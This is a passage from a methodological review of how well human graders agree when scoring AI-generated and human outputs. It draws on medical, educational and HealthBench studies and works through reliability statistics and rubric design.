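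Some researchers use transcripts and recordings together to rate motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. In *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation*, the researchers used the audio and transcripts divided into utterances to classify what the coach and patient said and to rate the coach's empathy on a seven-point scale. Having both lets graders hear the tone of voice and find a particular remark quickly, but the study did not compare this method with using either format alone.

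*How much of a psychotherapy session must be viewed* tested whether graders need the whole recording. Observers rated 48 therapists on qualities such as empathy after watching one minute, five minutes, 15 minutes or a full session. Ratings based on a segment correlated only modestly with ratings of the full session. Some of the gap must come from ordinary disagreement between observers, as the formula above implies. Longer segments didn't reliably bring the ratings closer to those for the full session, except for ratings of the therapeutic alliance, which is the working relationship between therapist and patient. Observers' confidence didn't predict how closely ratings of a segment would match ratings of the full session.

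### Interviews with an AI patient

Takahashi, Shikino and colleagues (2026), in *AI- vs Human-Based Assessment of Medical Interview Transcripts*, had two medical students, three junior doctors and two senior doctors interview ChatGPT, which played a 27-year-old man with weak legs. The interviews were spoken aloud, and five clinical instructors graded them from transcripts. The instructors scored 25 items from 0 to 5, for a maximum of 125 points.

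The ICC was 0.38 for one instructor and 0.75 for the average of all five, the gain that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The average scores of the seven interviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, while the five instructors' scores for the same interview typically had a standard deviation of about 8. If only one instructor graded the interviews, the choice of instructor could easily change which interview scored highest. The instructors disagreed this much even though they were all co-authors of the study and had discussed sample transcripts beforehand to agree on what the items meant.

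The low ICC can't be attributed to the transcripts, because the instructors used no other format. The study also included only seven interviews, all about one medical case. The researchers had removed two rubric items, on nonverbal behaviour and on the pace and flow of the interview, because graders would need sound and pictures to score them. This spared the instructors some guesswork and may have improved agreement, but the total no longer covered everything the rubric was designed to measure. Items on empathy remained, although the instructors couldn't hear how anyone spoke.

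The researchers also used two AI judges, GPT-o1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and described them as more reliable than the instructors, with ICCs of 0.77 and 0.82. These ICCs measure how well each model agreed with itself across five runs. A fairer comparison would be with one instructor who graded each transcript five times.

The reported correlations between the machine judges and the instructors, 0.90 and 0.87, may largely reflect agreement that some rubric items are harder than others. Their confidence intervals are the right width for a calculation across the 25 rubric items and much too narrow for one across the seven interviews, which suggests that the correlations were calculated across items. Recalculated from the average totals for the seven interviews, they are about 0.92 for GPT-o1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5 Pro. The correlation between the two models falls from the published 0.98 to about 0.70.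 With only seven interviews, all of these values are very uncertain.

### What carries over to AI outputs

A transcript of a consultation leaves out voices, faces and pauses, but someone who reads the transcript of a text chatbot conversation has what the user had, apart from timing and layout. The low reliability of empathy ratings in the experiment by Nicolai and colleagues is therefore no reason to expect low reliability when people grade a chatbot's empathy from text. Graders may still disagree about whether a reply was warm, but not about a tone of voice they had to imagine.

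The medical findings apply more directly to AI systems that do more than exchange text. A transcript of a call with a voice assistant leaves out tone and interruptions, just as a transcript of a consultation does. The findings also apply to the interviews in the study by Takahashi and colleagues, because the participants spoke aloud even though the patient was a machine. A transcript of an agent working on websites leaves out what appeared on the screen.

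The change in strictness that Nakatsuhara and colleagues found could also occur with AI outputs. If graders pass fewer runs in one format than in another, a pass mark chosen with the first format will be too lenient or too strict for the second, even if graders agree equally well in both. Evaluators would have to measure the direction of the change each time, since audio lowered scores for spoken English and raised them for shared decision-making.

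Findings about video are harder to apply to long agent runs. People who watch a recorded consultation from start to finish all see the same events in the same order, whereas readers of a very long transcript may skip different parts. The therapy study suggests that giving everyone the same short excerpt might not solve this, because a grader's impression of an excerpt can be a poor guide to the whole.

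## Which rubric items do graders disagree about?

Agreement can differ as much between two items in one rubric as between two studies. In recent evaluations, graders mostly agreed about whether an output contained particular content or whether its reasoning was sound, and disagreed about its tone, layout and sensitivity to the reader. Some of these differences are misleading, though, because an item can also get a low agreement coefficient when the outputs hardly differ on it.

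### The spread within single rubrics

*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models write illustrated explanations of school science and mathematics problems. Twenty graduate students in science subjects or education scored the same 30 explanations on seven items, each with three levels. They agreed least on the diagrams' layout and visual consistency, where Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.30. Alpha was between 0.64 and 0.68 for typography, teaching quality and the coordination of text with diagrams, and at least 0.80 for logical coherence and for whether the diagrams matched the problem.

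Agreement on medical texts also varies by rubric item. In *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three specialists scored 120 chatbot answers about this rare autoimmune disease. They agreed most about completeness and least about "humanity", meaning how well an answer considered the patient's emotional needs, dignity and individual differences. The three medical professionals who graded a maternal health assistant for *MATRI* (2026) agreed moderately about correctness and hardly at all about communication quality.

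In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists scored 140 texts that explained a proposed treatment to a patient. Doctors wrote half of the texts and an AI model wrote the other half. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors scored students' handwritten exam answers on six skills.

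| Study | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Logical coherence, 0.84 | Visual consistency, 0.30 | Alpha |
| Li and colleagues | Completeness, 0.76 | Humanity, 0.54 | ICC, one grader |
| *MATRI* | Correctness, 0.45 | Communication quality, 0.14 | Weighted kappa |
| Xie and colleagues | Alternative treatments, 0.94 | Basic information, 0.27 | ICC, one grader (calculated) |
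| Tang and colleagues, first round | Recognising constant acceleration, 0.93 | Mathematical procedures, 0.41 | ICC, one grader |

The coefficients and the graded work differ from row to row, so only the gap within each row is informative. Xie and colleagues published ICCs for the average of three graders, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 over 13 items. The table shows values for a single grader, calculated from those ICCs with the Spearman-Brown formula. Nine items reached 0.70, which Xie and colleagues counted as good, but only three would with a single grader. Their results table numbers the items without naming them, so the two topics in the table above are inferred from the order of the rubric's domains and their maximum scores.

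### Items on which the outputs hardly differ

Graders agreed least about basic information, even though it should be easy to check, probably because nearly all of the texts did well on it. Both the AI's and the doctors' texts had a median of 9 out of 10 for the two items on basic information. On alternative treatments, however, the AI's texts had a median of 5 out of 5 and the doctors' texts a median of 1, so graders could easily tell them apart.

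A rough calculation shows that the whole gap in ICC between alternative treatments and basic information could arise even if graders were equally precise on both. The two kinds of text differed by 3.15 points on alternative treatments, which by itself produces a variance of about 2.5 between texts. An ICC of 0.94 then implies an error variance of about 0.15. If the error variance were the same for basic information but the variance between texts were only 0.06, the ICC would be 0.06 / 0.21, or about 0.29.

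The same effect may explain part of the low alpha for visual consistency in the study by Bi and colleagues. Their machine judge's average scores for the ten AI models ranged only from 82% to 92% on this item, compared with 24% to 87% on matching the diagram to the problem. But the effect doesn't explain the low alpha for layout, where the averages ranged from 48% to 85%. That is a wider spread than for typography (72% to 98%), which had an alpha of 0.67. This comparison is only suggestive, because the machine judge's scores matched the graders' poorly on both visual consistency and layout.

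Li and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how much the specialists' scores for the same answer differed. The last two columns of the next table are standard deviations in points on the five-point scale, calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and ICCs.

| Item | ICC, one grader | Spread of all scores | Spread due to graders and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
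| Safety | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Readability | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Humanity | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Graders' scores for the same answer varied about twice as much for humanity as for completeness, even though the answers themselves also differed most in humanity. Graders were nearly as consistent about readability as about completeness, and the ICC for readability is lower mainly because the answers varied less on that item.

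The safety figure needs particular caution because it depends on a few answers. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the specialists gave a 4 in 336 of 360 cases, a 3 in the other 24, and never a 5, which the rubric defined as completely safe. With such scores, an ICC of 0.68 means that when one specialist marked an answer down, another did so about 70% of the time, which is fairly good agreement.

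### Items that leave the standard to the grader

Humanity, layout and communication quality all require graders to decide how much is enough. The wording of an item can create this problem, as it did in the physics rubric. Full marks on constant acceleration required a student to use gravity as the downward acceleration throughout and assume no horizontal acceleration, which an instructor can check line by line. Full marks on identifying principles required the solution to start with "a clear statement" of the principle or equation, and each instructor had to decide what counted as clear. The ICC was 0.93 for the acceleration item and 0.44 for the principles item.

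The lower agreement on process than on outcome in web-agent runs may have a similar origin.

Graders can also agree closely on subjective items. In the study of consent texts, the items that appear to cover writing style and overall satisfaction had average ICCs of 0.85 and 0.92, compared with 0.53 for basic information. The graders' two hours of training, which included practice scoring and discussion, may have given them a common standard that a different panel using the same rubric might not share.

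Bi and colleagues suggest that their visual items were poorly defined. They also blame their machine judge, which often failed to notice overlapping elements and misplaced labels. Those errors could explain why the machine disagreed with people, but not why people disagreed with each other.

### Items that combine several questions

In *MATRI*, communication quality covered readability, flow and tone. An answer can be easy to read but alarm a pregnant woman unnecessarily, so two experts who notice both qualities may score it differently because they weigh them differently.

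Suppose an item covers clarity and warmth, which vary independently and equally. One grader gives 80% of the weight to clarity and 20% to warmth, and another does the opposite. Even if both perceive each quality perfectly, the correlation between their scores is:

(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47

These graders would agree completely if the rubric had separate items for clarity and warmth. Combining the two in a single item reduces agreement less when the qualities tend to occur together. If clarity and warmth had a correlation of 0.5, the graders' scores on the combined item would correlate at 0.79.

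The visual items in the study by Bi and colleagues combined several judgments into one score. For layout, graders gave a single score covering overlaps, spacing and the drawing conventions of each subject, across all the diagrams in an explanation. They had to decide for themselves how to combine the diagrams, so if one of three had overlapping labels, one grader might choose the middle score and another the lowest. The machine judge instead scored the layout of each diagram separately, then combined the scores so that one poor diagram lowered the result substantially.

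### Middling work

Graders might also agree about very good and very bad work but disagree about work of middling quality. In the first round of the physics study, the ICC was 0.92 for seven answers that were clearly strong or weak, and 0.28 for three in between. Tang and colleagues conclude that partly correct answers are the main source of inconsistent scoring.

Readers can check this conclusion against the instructors' published scores. The paper describes its ICCs as applying to the average of all graders, but the scores reproduce those values only when the ICCs are calculated for a single grader. The scores also show that most of the gap between 0.92 and 0.28 comes from how the answers were grouped.

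| | Seven clear answers | Three middling answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between answers | 34.5 | 1.7 |
| Variance due to graders and error | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| ICC, one grader | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The clear answers had average scores ranging from 4.75 to the maximum of 18, while the middling ones ranged only from 11.5 to 14.25. The ICC for the clear answers would have fallen only to 0.89 if the instructors had scored them as inconsistently as the middling ones. The ICC for the middling answers would have risen only to 0.37 if the instructors had scored them as consistently as the clear ones.

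Middling answers may still have been harder to score, since the variance due to graders and error was about 50% higher for them. But three answers to one exam question are too few to establish this.

Comparisons between two outputs also suggest that close cases cause disagreement. For *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared AI-made PowerPoint versions of scientific figures. A machine judge's preference matched people's choices about half of the time, no better than chance, when it scored the two versions less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when its scores differed by more than ten points. These figures measure agreement between a machine and people, and they exclude cases in which people declared a tie. People agreed with each other on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged, which suggests that many of the comparisons were close for people too.

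### How items add up to a total

A total score can be much more reliable than the item scores in it, because errors on different items partly cancel. In the physics study, the instructors' total scores had an ICC of 0.88, even though two of the six items had ICCs below 0.45. Reporting only the total would hide the fact that most of the variance in a single instructor's score for mathematical procedures was noise.

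How much the total gains depends on whether a grader's errors are independent across items. Suppose a rubric has ten items, each with a reliability of 0.4 for one grader, and the true scores on any two items correlate at 0.5. If each item's scores have a variance of 1, then 0.4 of it is true variance and 0.6 is error. The total's true variance includes ten item variances and 90 covariances, one for each ordered pair of items:

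True variance = 10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 22

If the errors are independent, their variance in the total is 10 × 0.6 = 6. The reliability of the total is then 22 / 28, or 0.79.

Errors often aren't independent. A lenient grader may give a generous score on every item, and a good first impression may raise all the scores for one output. If errors on different items correlate at 0.3, the error variance of the total grows:

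Error variance = 10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 22.2

The reliability of the total falls to 22 / 44.2, or about 0.50, although no single item has become less reliable.

Adding items helps little here. A rubric with 50 such items would have a reliability of only 0.52, because the error shared across items grows with the true variance. Averaging three graders would raise the reliability of the ten-item total from 0.50 to 0.75, if they don't all share the same leniency. Error shared across items may be one reason Takahashi and colleagues found an ICC of only 0.38 for one instructor's total score on a medical interview, despite a rubric of 25 items.

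Shared errors can also make a rubric look better than it is. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items vary together. If each output in the example has a different grader, alpha rises from 0.71 with independent errors to 0.86 with shared ones, while agreement between graders on the total falls from 0.79 to 0.50. Alpha can't distinguish outputs that are good in every respect from graders who are generous in every respect, so researchers need outputs with more than one grader to tell the two apart.

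### Does a more detailed rubric help?

*PrismaCoder* (2026), a study of AI-written code, offers the most direct comparison of scoring with and without a rubric. Twenty people each gave overall scores to ten outputs and used a rubric to score ten others, so each of the 100 outputs had two human scores under each method. Three machine judges scored the same outputs both ways. Agreement between each machine and the people, measured by alpha, was 0.30–0.51 for overall scores and 0.86–0.92 with the rubric. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, rose less, from 0.28–0.44 to 0.64–0.67.

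The difference between the two measures suggests that the rubric helped partly by giving everyone the same scale. Without a rubric, two judges can rank outputs similarly but give them different scores, which lowers alpha but not a rank correlation. The study gives good reason to expect that rubrics would also help people agree with each other, but these coefficients only measure agreement between people and machines.

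In *WebDevJudge* (2025), human graders who compared websites built by AI agreed poorly at first. The researchers then wrote a "rubric tree" for each of 50 cases, which divided the user's request into specific requirements, and had two graders use it as a reference. They later used trees written by an AI model, and raw agreement on a sample of the final data reached 89.7%. However, a tree written for one request is more specific than a general rubric that has to cover every output.

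In the second round, Tang and colleagues replaced their physics rubric with a checklist that awarded points for particular steps and results. The overall ICC rose from 0.88 to 0.94, and the ICC for middling answers rose from 0.28 to 0.89. However, the instructors scored ten different answers in the second round, and all four gave full marks to three of them, compared with only one in the first round.

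The answers classed as middling also seem to have varied much more in the second round. Judging by the published averages, an ICC of 0.89 is possible only if this group included an answer that scored about 6 or 7 out of 20. In the first round, the researchers had classed answers at that level as clearly weak. The typical spread of the four scores for one answer is a fairer comparison. Excluding answers that every grader gave full marks, this spread fell from about 1.9 points to 1.6, even though the maximum score rose from 18 to 20. The checklist may well have helped, but by much less than one would think from the ICCs.

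A rubric should improve accuracy as well as agreement. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people who compared two outputs directly chose the better one 66.9% of the time. When people scored outputs with a rubric, the better one scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Direct comparison was more accurate even though two people gave the same preference in only 55.3% of cases.

We should expect that low figure from people who judge independently but imperfectly. If two people each choose the better output 66.9% of the time, they will agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of cases. The majority choice of five such people would be right about 79% of the time, so discarding these comparisons because of the low agreement would lose useful evidence.

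More detail can make scoring worse, at least for machine judges. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of using AI models to score essays, biology answers, DNA-ordering tasks and responses to harmful requests. A single prompt containing the whole rubric came closest to the experts' scores. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria did consistently worse. The weights came from a small set of artificial examples, so the weighting may have caused the worse results, rather than the splitting. People may also benefit more than models from smaller questions, since they have to remember what they have read.

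### Yes/no items, examples and dropped items

Some researchers prefer yes/no items because they seem easier to answer consistently. Yang and colleagues gave their human graders 16 such items for AI-built web pages, including whether the page loads without a fatal error. They adapted the criteria to 14 kinds of page and calculated the overall scores for functionality and aesthetics from the individual answers. Graders therefore didn't have to decide how much each quality should count, which should prevent disagreements like those over how to weigh clarity against warmth. However, the researchers didn't compare the yes/no items with a graded scale.

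Switching to yes/no answers can raise raw agreement simply because graders match more often by chance, and it usually lowers reliability, as the cut-off did for the rubric scores of web-agent runs. If one yes/no question has a reliability of 0.41, the combined score from three such questions about the same quality would have a reliability of about 0.68, provided their errors are independent. Yes/no items are therefore most useful when several replace one broad item, or when the new question is clearer than the old one.

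Training with examples doesn't guarantee agreement. Bi and colleagues showed their graders a good and a bad example for every item, discussed borderline cases with them, and paid particular attention to layout and visual consistency, yet those two items had the lowest alphas. In a pilot with five explanations, alpha "across all dimensions" exceeded 0.60. If this was a single overall figure, agreement on the two items could easily have been low in the pilot too, since the seven final alphas also average 0.61. The specialists in the study by Li and colleagues also had a manual with illustrative examples, and still disagreed about humanity. Neither study had an untrained group, so agreement might have been even lower without the examples.

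A badly chosen example can make grading worse. Tang and colleagues also had the AI model GPT-4o score the physics answers, with and without an example of an answer that had earned full marks. For one answer, the instructors' average score was 14.5, while GPT-4o's was between 9 and 13 without the example and between 3 and 6 with it. The researchers think the perfect example made the model give less partial credit. Human graders may react differently, but it seems sensible to show them examples from the middle of the scale as well as the ends.

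The remaining option is to drop the items on which graders disagree, but this may do little for the reliability of the total score. If the seven items used by Bi and colleagues had equal variances, true scores that correlated at 0.5 and independent errors, the reliability of their sum would be 0.86 for one grader. Dropping the two weak visual items would raise it only to 0.89. The rubric would also no longer cover whether the diagrams were tidy and consistent, which matters to students learning from them.

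Dropping the humanity item from the patient education rubric might have been a worse mistake. Li and colleagues had ten patients put questions to three of the AI models and rate their satisfaction with the answers. The patients' average ratings ranked the models in the same order as the specialists' humanity scores, and in a different order from their accuracy scores. With only three models this could be a coincidence, and the completeness scores gave the same order. But it suggests that an item can measure something patients care about even when graders disagree about how to score individual answers on it.

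### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreement reflects reasonable differences in what people want, but all of these remedies treat it as a fault. If half of the patients like a warm tone and half find it patronising, a rubric that makes every grader reward warmth will produce high agreement and hide the difference. *WebDevJudge*, by contrast, says that preferences about websites may reflect subjective bias rather than objective quality. That is reasonable when the question is whether the features a user asked for work, but less convincing when it is whether people will like the site.

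One of the four physics instructors seems to have applied different standards from the others, giving less credit for partly correct work and more for good work. In the first round, this instructor gave six of the ten answers the lowest score of any instructor, including all three middling answers and the two weakest. The instructor gave the other four answers the highest or joint highest score. (One of these scores was 20 out of a possible 18, which must be a mistake in the scoring or in the published table.) On the middling answers, about two-thirds of the variance due to graders and error came from differences in overall strictness, and this instructor accounted for much of it. To resolve the disagreement, the four instructors would have to decide how much credit partly correct work should earn.

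Evaluators can separate differences in standards from carelessness by asking graders to score some outputs again, after a delay long enough that they don't remember their first scores. Suppose two graders' scores on an item correlate at 0.4. If each grader's new scores correlate at 0.9 with their own earlier ones, about half of the variance in scores comes from stable personal standards and only a tenth from noise. If that correlation is also 0.4, the graders have no stable differences in standards, and all of their disagreement is noise.

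When differences between graders are stable, the people designing the evaluation need to decide whose standard it should represent. If the evaluation checks compliance with a policy, the people responsible for the policy can choose one standard and write it into the rubric. To predict how users will react, it is better to recruit graders who resemble the users and publish the distribution of their scores, since an average of 3 can mean that everyone found an answer acceptable or that half loved it and half hated it.

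## How well do clinicians agree when they grade AI answers?

Clinicians who grade AI answers sometimes agree almost perfectly and sometimes hardly at all. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.03 for one of the scores experts gave to AI counselling sessions. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.97 for doctors who scored AI diagnoses. Both figures measure the reliability of a single grader's scores, and both groups read plain text, so presentation format doesn't explain the gap.

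### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025, is the source of a very large set of physicians' grades. Each test case is a conversation that ends with a message from the user. An AI model writes the next reply, and a machine judge decides whether the reply meets each item of a rubric written by physicians. The items cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and whether the reply follows instructions. Each item is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and unsafe advice. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, the score for a reply is:

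score = (points for all items met) / (total of the positive points available)

Suppose a rubric has three desirable items worth 10, 6 and 4 points and one error worth −5. A reply that meets the first two items but also makes the error gets a score of (10 + 6 − 5) / 20 = 0.55. A second grader who doesn't think the reply made the error would give it 0.80, although the two graders agree on three of the four items. Real rubrics are usually longer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to score the AI summaries in Google's search results, with 12 items for a typical summary.

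To check the machine judge, OpenAI asked physicians to grade replies on 34 rubric items that apply to many conversations. In the data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no grades on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one rubric item.

OpenAI measures agreement on these cases with macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is the number of cases that both graders marked "met", divided by the average number that each of them marked "met". F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, notes that macro-F1 is therefore less affected than raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other.

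Macro-F1 can look higher than it is, because two people who grade at random will get about 0.50. If both graders give "met" equally often, it converts directly to kappa:

κ = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

In HealthBench, physicians agree with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73 (a kappa of about 0.14 to 0.46), depending on the theme of the conversation. The benchmark's machine judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.709 (a kappa of about 0.42), but neither level is high.

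Hisada and colleagues found slightly higher agreement when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether a reply met each rubric item, and they agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. The physicians also reviewed the adapted rubric itself and agreed on 93.7% of its items, but in nearly all of those cases both physicians had approved the item. They flagged 65 items between them and gave the same flag to only about one, so kappa for the review was close to zero.

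### Where the variance in HealthBench grades lies

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to find the sources of disagreement in OpenAI's data. Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases. The researchers first divided the variance in the grades into three parts:

- 15.8% came from the rubric item, because replies meet some items more often than others.
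- 2.4% came from the physician, because some physicians are stricter overall.
- 81.8% was left over.

The share of "met" verdicts typically varied by about 17 percentage points between items and about 7 points between physicians. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

The 2.4% figure covers only how strict each physician is overall. A physician may be lenient about most items but demanding about, say, whether a reply refers the user to emergency care. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for such differences, the share of variance attributed to the items fell by half. Personal standards may therefore account for about 10% of the variance, mostly because physicians apply particular items differently.

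### What the remaining 81.8% can mean

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% of the variance as physicians' differing reactions to particular cases, plus random inconsistency. But their model has no term for the case, so this remainder also includes real differences between replies. If both physicians notice that one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, the resulting difference in grades between the replies is part of the 81.8% even though the physicians agree.

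The disagreement rate gives an estimate of how much of the remaining 81.8% of the variance is disagreement. For yes-or-no grades, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree about it. That probability is about 0.22, so the variance within cases is 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. The other 39% comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree. The rubric items account for at most 15.8 points of this 39%, so at least 23 of the 81.8 points reflect shared verdicts about particular replies, and at most 59 reflect disagreement.

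The data can't show how much of the disagreement would persist if the same physicians graded the cases again, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. Random inconsistency could be substantial. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time.

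Two physicians' grades can't show whether physicians overall are evenly divided on a reply. The two could disagree if half of all physicians would pass it, but also if nine in ten would.

### Missing context and middling answers

Borgohain and Mariathas tested many possible predictors of disagreement and found most of them weak. No two medical specialties had clearly different disagreement rates. Graders disagreed more on items that called for a value judgement than on factual ones, but the wording of items and the length of replies together explained only about 1% of the variance.

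Missing information was one of the stronger predictors. In a separate process, physicians had labelled some of HealthBench's conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Reference |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

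The disagreement rate slightly more than doubled, from about 13% to 28%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical uncertainty, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect in either direction is possible.

This pattern makes sense. If the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, physicians can agree that a good reply should say so. But if a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child and doesn't mention the child's weight, one physician may want the AI to ask for the weight, while another may accept a table of doses by weight.

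Missing context explains only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better prompts would leave most disagreement in place. That is probably true, but the percentage understates the possible gain. If cases with missing context were disputed as often as those with no uncertainty, the number of disputed cases in the table would fall 31%, from about 1,640 to 1,130. Even a large difference in rates explains little variance, because a yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict case by case.

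The 31% figure depends on the assumption that the missing context causes the disagreement, which the study doesn't establish. The comparison doesn't appear to adjust for which rubric items the physicians were grading. Items about whether the AI sought more context had the highest disagreement rate of the seven groups of items, at 30.0%. These items may be hard for physicians to apply, and may come up more often in conversations with missing context.

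Disagreement also varied with the quality of the reply. It was highest for middling replies and lowest for those that nearly everyone passed, which resembles what Tang and colleagues found for physics answers. This is partly arithmetic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" verdicts. If at least 94% of verdicts are "met", two physicians can split on at most 12% of cases, and the observed rate for such replies was 1.9%. When the researchers excluded a case's own grades from the measure of quality, the effect remained but explained only 3.0% of the variance.

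The study gives better evidence of agreement about good replies than about bad ones. The lowest quality band included every reply with a pass rate below 50%, and physicians still disagreed in 38.5% of those cases.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

AI replies about mental health may be especially hard to grade, because a reply that helps one person can harm another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, then independently rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

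| Quality | ICC, one grader | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
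| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All ratings pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

The pooled ICC of 0.269 is higher than the ICC for six of the eight qualities. As with a pooled kappa, part of it comes only from graders agreeing that some qualities generally score better than others.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B asked whether the reply would encourage the user to seek help. Psychiatrist C, the strictest overall, was concerned about whether the reply suited the user's culture and circumstances.

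The interviews are most informative about the item on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would resolve such differences, because a psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They may be right about empathy or about how directive a reply to a suicidal user should be. The dispute over boundaries looks easier to narrow. The rubric could ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, and A and C would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about how much the disclaimer matters, but whoever designs the rubric could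 settle that once by setting the weights.

With only three psychiatrists, it is also hard to tell whether one psychiatrist's approach reflects a shared school of thought or personal habit. Each explained their approach after finishing the ratings, and none rated the same reply twice.

The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score for every quality but elsewhere treat high scores on the two harm items as a sign of more harm. They conclude that C, who averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, saw the replies as more dangerous than the other graders did. If 5 meant safest, C saw them as less dangerous, which would not fit well with the view that C was consistently strict. Scores this close to the maximum would also vary little between replies, which alone could lower the ICC.

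The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on ADHD. Their scores differed from their joint average by about 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between the two topics is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

### How the ICC and alpha can have opposite signs

For boundaries, the ICC was slightly positive and alpha was clearly negative. This can happen when two graders put replies in the same order but one consistently gives lower scores. For example, if one grader scores four replies 4, 4, 5 and 5 and another scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.07 and alpha is −0.58.

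The ICC is positive because the two graders' scores rise and fall together. Their difference in strictness makes the ICC smaller but can't make it negative. Alpha is negative because two scores for the same reply differ more, on average, than two scores drawn from the whole pool. Scores for the same reply always come from different graders and so differ by three points, while scores drawn from the pool often come from the same grader and then differ by one point at most.

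When the same k graders score a large number of outputs, alpha for numerical scores is negative if:

σ²(outputs) < σ²(graders) / k

The boundaries scores meet this condition. Grader A averaged 3.82 and grader C averaged 2.13, so the variance between graders was at least 0.71, and a third of that is 0.24. The ICC of 0.087 means that real differences between replies accounted for 8.7% of the total variance. If scores had been spread evenly from 1 to 5, the total variance would have been about 2 and the replies' share of it less than 0.2, which is below 0.24.

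The positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together slightly, although their averages were very different. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low.

### What produces high agreement?

Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues gave six AI models 30 descriptions of real patients, in English and in Polish. For each patient, doctors had prepared an answer key with the plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the tests needed, the final diagnosis and whether the patient had to go to hospital. Two physicians used the key to give each of the 360 answers a score out of 24. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.972 for a single grader's scores and 0.986 for the average of the two graders' scores.

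The ICC was high partly because the answers varied widely in quality. GPT-5 averaged about 19 points, and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, averaged about 11. The graders also agreed closely, giving identical totals to 235 of the 360 answers and usually differing by only one or two points on the rest. These counts suggest an error variance of about 1, which together with the ICC implies that the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. If that standard deviation had been only 2 points, the ICC would still have been about 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.

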